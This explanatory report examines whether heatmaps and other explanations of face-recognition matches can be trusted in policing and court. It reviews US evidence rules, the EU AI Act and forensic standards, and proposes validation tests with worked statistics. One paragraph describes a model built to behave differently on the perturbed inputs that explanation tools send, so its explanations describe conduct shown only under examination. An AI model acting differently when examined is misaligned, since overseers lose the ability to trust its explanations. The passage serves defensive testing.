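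The redraft deals directly with systems that nobody can explain. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The accompanying note says that if the process cannot be explained, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But the note also allows an expert to instead describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

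Courts would probably settle most arguments about matchers under that exception. A prosecutor could offer the score without a heatmap if an expert had good error rates from conditions similar to those in the case. A heatmap without such error rates would not be enough, since it can show which parts of an image affected the score but not how often the matcher is wrong. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the output can be reproduced, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works. A faithful explanation could help with the last of these.

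### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates the system before anyone uses it in a case. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies remote biometric identification as high-risk. That category covers searches that identify people without their active involvement, such as a search for the shop thief in a police gallery. It does not cover systems used only for verification, such as face unlock on a phone.

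Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and its known limits. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain its output. If a matcher comes with heatmaps, the instructions must describe them, but the words "where applicable" mean that a vendor doesn't have to build them. The information goes to the police force that uses the system, and Article 13 gives the suspect no right to see it.

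Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the system when necessary. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage.

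The word "separately" matters a great deal. In the earlier invented example, reviewers who saw the word "match" caught 35 of 50 false matches and missed 30%. If two such reviewers made their errors independently, both would miss

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

or 9% of the false matches, between four and five of the 50. If the same things misled both of them, they would miss up to 30%, or 15 of the 50, and the second reviewer would add nothing. A persuasive heatmap shown to both could push them in the same direction. A police force could reduce this risk by having the second reviewer compare the photographs without the score, the heatmap or the first reviewer's opinion.

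Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law may restrict this right, which could exclude many police investigations.

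Suppose that the right applies and an innocent man asks why he was arrested. A useful answer would be that a search ranked him third of 200 candidates with a score of 0.46, that two officers compared the photographs, and that a witness then picked him from a photo array. He could understand that reason, and no one would have to look inside the matcher to give it. He would learn almost nothing about the system's role from a heatmap that marks his eyebrows. Article 26 also bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a retrospective biometric search.

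Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for such systems, including Articles 13 and 14, until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk systems.

### How facial examiners give their reasons

Forensic examiners had rules for explaining a face comparison long before face recognition models came with heatmaps. Most of the guidance comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), based in the United States, and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). Both recommend morphological analysis, in which an examiner compares the form and position of facial features one by one. FISWG publishes a list of features to consider, including the ears, hairline, facial lines, scars and moles.

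The examiner first assesses what each image can show, then compares the features, weighs the results and has a second examiner verify the work. Under ENFSI's guideline on evaluative reporting, examiners should base their conclusion on a likelihood ratio.

For the thief's still, the examiner might write in the notes that both men have a notch in the rim of the left ear, but that only the custody photograph shows a mole on the cheek. The examiner would then have to decide whether blur could have hidden the mole in the still. If so, the difference is weak evidence, but if the cheek is sharp enough to show a mole of that size, the missing mole is strong evidence that these are different men.

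Unlike an examiner's notes, which describe the two photographs, a heatmap describes the matcher. It can highlight the ear and the cheek, but it can't identify a notch in the ear or a missing mole. It also doesn't distinguish a real difference from one caused by blur, or show how rare a notched ear is.

Examiners may not know exactly what led them to a conclusion, so the reasons they give could be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. But a second examiner can look for the notch and the mole without knowing how the first examiner reached the conclusion. The second examiner can check a language model's claims about the faces in the same way, but can't check a heatmap just by looking at the photographs.

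FISWG and ENFSI ask for an intelligible, checkable reason and for human verification, and neither a heatmap nor a feature analysis can replace the examiner's own comparison. Showing an examiner either one could also create a legal problem. In a firearms case that the New Jersey Appellate Division discusses in its Arteaga ruling, an expert said he based his conclusion on an ordinary comparison microscope. But he had been unable to reach a conclusion until he used a new device and its software, so the court required a hearing on whether the new technology was reliable.

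The same reasoning could apply to a facial examiner whose opinion changes from "inconclusive" to "support for the same person" after seeing a heatmap. A laboratory can avoid the problem by having examiners record their comparison before they see any of the matcher's output.

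## What tests should an explanation pass before it is used?

An agency can look up how to measure a matcher's error rates, but no standard appears to set an acceptable error rate for explanations. NIST's principles describe what an explanation should achieve without limiting how often it may fail. Forensic validation rules describe how to test a comparison method, but not how to test an explanation of its results. An agency that combined NIST's principles with the validation rules would have most of what it needs.

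### What the published standards cover

For NIST, Phillips and colleagues set out four principles of explainable AI. Two are already familiar: an explanation should be meaningful to its users, and it should have explanation accuracy. The other two are:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

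A random heatmap would pass the "explanation" test, and people in the age-guessing experiment even found random heatmaps fairly understandable. Explanation accuracy and knowledge limits therefore matter most for serious decisions. Phillips and colleagues warn that an inaccurate account of which parts of a face are useful could lead an examiner to a wrong decision.

An earlier version of the principles, *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020), dealt specifically with faces. It gives the example of a matcher designed for frontal photographs, which should refuse to compare two non-frontal images and alert the operator. An investigative search that returns candidates however weak their scores does the opposite. Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on testing knowledge limits, so they did not discuss how to test them.

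In a passage on voice recognition, Phillips and Przybocki write that measurement must prove that an explanation represents the system's reasoning. At the time, they found no performance metrics for explanations. They describe a study in which birdwatchers judged a bird classifier's written explanations, but say that existing work had not explicitly addressed whether explanations reflect a network's decision process. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues listed several tests, including deleting important pixels, but did not choose between them or set a pass mark.

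Forensic science has stricter rules. PCAST, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* in 2016. The report separates two kinds of validity, which correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702:

- A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use.
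- It has validity as applied if the examiner can apply it reliably, did so in this case, and claims no more than the studies support.

PCAST evaluated methods such as DNA analysis, fingerprints and bitemarks, but not face recognition, though its definitions still apply. A matcher is an "objective" method because software carries out every step, and a laboratory can validate it one step at a time. Adding a reviewer who must judge what a heatmap means makes the combined procedure "subjective". For subjective methods, PCAST accepts only "black-box" studies as evidence, in which many examiners judge many samples with known answers. Validating the matcher therefore doesn't validate the combination of matcher, heatmap and reviewer.

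The main international standard for biometric tests is ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021). Its tests use only match scores and decisions, so testers need no detailed knowledge of the algorithm. It leaves out human factors and has no clause on explanations, although it is due for revision. A technical report on biometric testing, ISO/IEC (2022), mentions human factors and recommends matching tests to risks. OSAC, a body at NIST that works on forensic standards, offers advice on designing studies of examiners' accuracy, but the advice is not a standard.

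| Document | Accuracy of matches | Accuracy of explanations | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | a separate matter | yes, but without a pass mark | partly, to test whether users understand |
| PCAST | yes, for forensic comparisons in general | no | yes |
| ISO/IEC, 2021 standard | yes | no | no |
| OSAC | no | no | yes, as advice |

### A sequence of seven tests

The sequence of tests below, including its numerical limits, is a proposal, not a published standard. It applies PCAST's criteria to explanations and adds tests for the main faults found in earlier experiments.

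| Step | Measure | The explanation fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact claim | whether analysts agree on which results would refute it | they disagree |
| 2. Change the alleged cause in cases with known causes | share of wrong predictions | the share could exceed the agreed limit, or one fixed explanation for every case does as well |
| 3. Repeat with other random seeds, reasonable settings and slightly altered images | share of repeats that reach a different conclusion although the matcher behaves the same | it is above 5% |
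| 4. Test real false matches and casework-quality images from each demographic group | share of wrong predictions in each group | any group could exceed the limit |
| 5. Measure reviewers with and without the explanation | false matches caught and true matches accepted, counted separately | reviewers catch fewer false matches than with the decision alone |
| 6. Fix the software version | share of stored cases that give the same scores and explanations again | any case differs without a known reason |
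| 7. Monitor use | failures on test cases hidden in ordinary work | there are more than the limit makes plausible |

PCAST also sets conditions for the studies. Researchers should set the design and analysis in advance, and someone with no stake in the result should run or oversee the work. Other scientists should be able to check the data, and separate groups should reach similar results.

Independence matters because a vendor could cheat. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but differently on the altered inputs that explanation methods such as LIME send to it, so the explanation describes behaviour that the model shows only when it is being examined. A tester can make this attack harder by using realistic edits and not telling the vendor which ones.

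### Stating a claim that can fail

"The matcher relied on the beard" is not a testable claim, because it doesn't specify what result would refute it. For the two bearded men with a score of 0.46, an analyst could instead write: "If we realistically edit out both men's beards, this version of the matcher will score the pair below 0.40. If we instead alter an equally large area of their foreheads, the score will stay above 0.40." A score of 0.41 without the beards, or 0.35 with the altered foreheads, would refute this claim.

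A heatmap makes no testable prediction until someone adds a rule for reading it. The rule might be that hiding the part of the image under the brightest tenth of the map breaks the match, while hiding an equally large area elsewhere does not. The analyst has to choose the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, if a map fails with the brightest tenth but passes with the brightest fifth, the analyst could report only the pass.

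The inpainting game supplies cases for step 2, because its designers know which region distinguishes the faces. To test a claim about a template feature, the analyst would remove the feature from both templates, then edit the photographs to confirm the result.

A test should include matches with different causes. If 70% of the matches depend on the eyes and nose, a program that marks the eyes and nose on every face, without using the matcher, will be right 70% of the time. A heatmap method that is right 75% of the time is only slightly better, so the test report should include the score of such a program as a baseline.

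The test should also alter the image in different ways from the method that produced the explanation. If the method blacks out patches to make its map, the tester should repaint or relight the face instead, which avoids the circularity of the deletion test.

### Repeating the explanation

PCAST calls a method repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result from them. Both are probabilities that have to be measured in a study. For a heatmap, testing repeatability means running the same software again with new random masks, and testing reproducibility means letting several analysts choose their own reasonable settings.

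When an explanation is run more than once, the map may change slightly, but the conclusion should stay the same. If the brightest spot on the map moves from the left eye to the right, and covering either eye alone doesn't affect the decision, both maps may be acceptable descriptions of a face with redundant features. The explanation fails if one run supports the claim "without the beard, there is no match" and another contradicts it.

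Testing an explanation with small changes to the photograph, such as saving it again with slightly stronger compression, takes more care. If the match score falls from 0.46 to 0.39, the matcher itself has become unstable, and a faithful explanation should change too. A fair test compares versions of the photograph on which the matcher behaves the same way, both before and after the interventions.

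Even if 20 repeats of one case all agree, the conclusion could still change in up to 14% of further repeats, by the calculation in the next section. Agreement is also not evidence of accuracy, because an edge detector gives the same wrong explanation every time.

### How many cases are enough?

If an explanation method fails with probability p in each case, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Suppose it does get through. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which such luck would have a chance of only 5%:

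(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, called the rule of three, works well for about 30 or more cases. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, applies it to false match rates, but the arithmetic is the same for explanations.

| Independent cases, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
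| 3,000 | 0.1% |

PCAST recommends that experts tell juries the upper limit on the error rate. After 100 tests without an error, for example, an expert should say that the rate could be as high as 3%, not that it is zero.

The numbers in the table are minimums. A single failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. A method's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.5%, the method has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure.

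Weak methods are much cheaper to rule out. In the inpainting game, the best method at the looser setting, DISE, failed to flip the identity in 18.4% of the triplets. The chance that such a method would get through 20 independent cases without a failure is

0.816^20 ≈ 0.017

or less than 2%. An agency should therefore start with 20 or 30 cases and pay for a large study only if the method survives them.

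These figures assume the cases are independent. Three hundred heatmaps of the same pair do not count as 300 independent cases, and neither do 300 pairs made from photographs of 30 people. If each of those 30 people contributes ten cases and failures for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55. The upper limit is then about 5.5% instead of 1%. For 300 independent pairs of strangers, the tester needs photographs of 600 people.

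### Finding real false matches

Step 4 needs real false matches, which are rare. At an FMR of one in a million, finding 300 of them takes about 300 million comparisons between different people.

This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If a laboratory has one photograph each of 25,000 people, it can compare

25,000 × 24,999 / 2 ≈ 312 million

pairs, and should find about 312 false matches. If the same few people appear in many of them, though, the number of independent cases is smaller. The laboratory would then test each explanation's prediction by changing the region or feature it names, and separately changing something else of similar size.

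The limit has to hold for each demographic group, because a good average could hide a group for which the explanations often fail. Testing a 1% limit takes at least 300 failure-free cases per group. Eight groups need 2,400 cases, or 7,200 if each group is tested on sharp, moderately blurred and very poor images. If an agency can't collect enough cases for a group, it can say only that the explanations are untested for that group.

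The test images must also resemble the agency's own. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) emphasised that a method is valid only for the kinds of problem tested in a study. A heatmap method that passes with passport photographs is therefore not yet valid for stills from a shop camera.

An unrealistic test design can hide many errors. Some firearms studies always included the gun that had fired the questioned ammunition, so examiners could find the answer by elimination. According to PCAST, such studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a factor of 100. Tests of face searches have a similar problem if the gallery always contains the right person.

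A method that stays within its knowledge limits will sometimes give no explanation for a match. This is good behaviour, but including these cases in the total can make the failure rate look too low. PCAST gives the extreme example of 1,000 tests with 990 inconclusive results, ten false positives and no correct answers. The error rate is 1% if all the tests are counted, but 100% if only the conclusive ones are. Testers of explanations should therefore count failures as a share of the explanations that reviewers would see, and separately report how often the method gave none.

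### Testing reviewers

A faithful explanation can still lead reviewers to make worse decisions, so step 5 tests the reviewers. It needs at least three groups: one sees only the photographs, one also sees the matcher's decision, and one sees the photographs, the decision and the explanation. A fourth group could see an explanation made for a different pair of photographs. If this group did as well as the group with the right explanation, any benefit would not come from the explanation's content.

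The participants should be the agency's own reviewers, working under their usual time limits. The study also has to report results for false and true matches separately.

Small studies would miss serious harm. Suppose that reviewers who see only the decision catch a share p₁ of the false matches, and those who also see the explanation catch a share p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs about

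n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of false matches. A fall from 70% to 50% takes about 90 judgements per group, but a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370. If each reviewer judges many pairs, the study needs more, because one person's judgements are not independent. An agency should decide beforehand how large a fall it would refuse to accept, and choose the size of the study accordingly. A small study that finds "no significant difference" may have had little chance of finding one.

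The same study can test whether reviewers understand what they see. Phillips and colleagues describe a method called counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts how the output would change if the input were different. For example, a reviewer could look at the heatmap and predict whether the two men would still match if both shaved. If reviewers predict no better with the heatmap than without it, they have not learned from it what the match depends on, even if they say it is clear.

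### Updates and daily use

The results apply only to the software the laboratory tested, including the matcher, the program that crops the faces, the threshold, the explanation method and all its settings. The agency should store a set of cases and rerun them after every update. If the matcher's scores change, the agency has to repeat steps 2 to 5, because an explanation that was faithful to the old version may not be faithful to the new one. If only the screen layout changes, repeating the test with reviewers may be enough.

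Monitoring is difficult because nobody knows the right answer in most real cases. An agency can instead mix pairs with known answers into ordinary work, without telling reviewers which they are. Suppose it checks 100 explanations for these pairs each month, the agreed limit is a 1% failure rate, and it suspends the tool after four or more failures in a month. A tool that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 2% chance of suspension in any month. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the chance of suspension in the first month is about 74%.

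The agency should also review its records whenever other evidence shows that a match was false. The records can show whether the explanation gave any warning of the error and how the reviewer responded, though one case is weak evidence of the failure rate.

### Would a likelihood ratio be more useful?

A court that wants to know how strong a match is would learn more from a well-calibrated likelihood ratio and known error rates than from any explanation of the score. These numbers also need testing, but the tests for them are much better defined than the tests for explanations.

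The simplest version needs only two error rates. If a matcher accepts nearly all mates and the plausible upper limit on its FMR is 3%, a match multiplies the odds by at least about 1 / 0.03 ≈ 33. Finding no false matches in 100 comparisons gives a laboratory roughly that 3% limit, so it can support a ratio of about 33, not an infinite one. To support a ratio of 1,000, it needs about 3,000 comparisons without a false match.

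A ratio calculated from the match score itself can be more informative, because a score of 0.80 is stronger evidence than one that barely passes the threshold. But the function that converts scores into ratios has to be calibrated. This means that when the system reports a ratio of 1,000, that result should really be 1,000 times as common among mate pairs as among non-mate pairs. An analyst checks this with pairs of people who played no part in fitting the function. Here is an invented check with 10,000 mate pairs and one million non-mate pairs:

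| Reported ratio | Mate pairs with this ratio | Non-mate pairs with this ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 400 (4%) | 4,000 (0.4%) | 10 |
| about 100 | 900 (9%) | 900 (0.09%) | 100 |
| about 1,000 | 500 (5%) | 250 (0.025%) | 200 |

The first two rows are well calibrated. In the last row, the system overstates the evidence by a factor of five, so an expert who told a jury "1,000" would be wrong, even though the matcher separates the two kinds of pairs well.

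Checking high ratios takes a lot of data. If the last row were correct, only one non-mate pair in 20,000 would fall into it. Under the "rule of 30" that Iyer describes, a tester needs to observe about 30 errors to estimate an error rate to within 30% of its value with 90% confidence. For this row, that means about 600,000 independent non-mate comparisons.

Analysts also use a single measure for the whole test, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

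C = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mate pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mate pairs]

A perfect system would have a cost of 0, and a system that always reports a ratio of 1, which gives no information, has a cost of exactly 1. Confident mistakes raise the cost sharply. A ratio of 1,000 adds almost 10 to the average if the people are different, but only 0.001 if they are the same. To separate poor calibration from poor discrimination, the analyst finds the rising function that converts these test scores into ratios with the lowest possible cost. The actual cost minus this minimum is the loss from poor calibration.

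A calibrated ratio is correct on average for pairs like those in the calibration set, but the pair in a particular case may be different. A good explanation could help with this problem. Suppose a general set of photographs gives the score for the two bearded men a ratio of 1,000, and an intervention shows that the match depends on their beards. The analyst should then calibrate again with pairs in which both men have full beards. If strangers in that set reach the score five times as often, and photographs of the same man reach it as often as before, the ratio falls to 200.

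Here, the explanation shows which comparison set the expert should have used. It does not add to the evidence, and the jury still receives a number that other experts can check.

### How much testing does each use need?

A heatmap needs far more testing if a prosecutor will use it to persuade a jury than if a developer will use it to find a fault. Phillips and Przybocki compare users by how quickly they must act and how much detail they need. A police officer deciding whether to bring in a suspect needs only a brief explanation, while a convicted person preparing an appeal may want the smallest details. The brief explanation needs at least as much testing, because the officer has the least time to notice an error and the suspect may be detained within the hour.

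The following ranking instead uses the harm that a wrong explanation can do. Like the sequence of tests, it is a proposal.

| Use | Possible harm | Tests needed | What the explanation may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| debugging a matcher | a developer wastes time or misses a fault | steps 1 and 2, on a small scale | suggest an experiment |
| prompting a second look | a reviewer relaxes when there is no warning | all seven, perhaps with a 5% limit | send a match back for review |
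| justifying an arrest | an innocent person is arrested | all seven, with a 1% limit for each group | count against an arrest, but never in favour of it |
| testifying in court | an innocent person is convicted | all seven, by independent groups, and a test on the pair itself | support a precise claim about the matcher |

Developers can tolerate many wrong explanations because they can test each one before changing the matcher. If a heatmap leads them to suspect that baseball caps cause false matches, they can remove the caps from a thousand photographs and measure the false match rate again.

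A tool that warns reviewers to look again at some matches also affects how they treat the rest. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches, 50 of them false, and the tool flags 60% of the false matches and 10% of the true ones. It would then flag 30 false matches and 95 true ones. The other 875 matches would still include 20 false ones, or 2.3%, compared with 5% of all 1,000. If reviewers take the absence of a warning as a sign that a match is correct and check it less carefully, more false matches may get through than without the tool. The test in step 5 should therefore report separately how many false matches reviewers catch when the tool gives no warning.

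An explanation should never count in favour of an arrest, even if it is faithful. If two men have similar eyes and noses, the match score already reflects that similarity, so a heatmap that marks those features is not a second reason for an arrest. An explanation can, however, give the officer a reason to doubt the score if it shows that the match depends on a cap or a shadow.

PCAST requires a higher standard in court than in an investigation, where police may use a wider range of methods, and it says in its addendum that it did not address investigative use. This leaves a gap for face recognition, because a strict standard applied only at trial would not have protected Robert Williams, who was arrested without a court testing the match.

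In court, the jury has to decide about one pair of photographs, so validity as applied requires a test on that pair as well as average failure rates. For the bearded men, the expert would remove the beards in several ways, make comparable changes elsewhere on the face, and report every score. The defence should be able to run the same test with its own edits, and if those edits give a different answer, the jury should hear both results.
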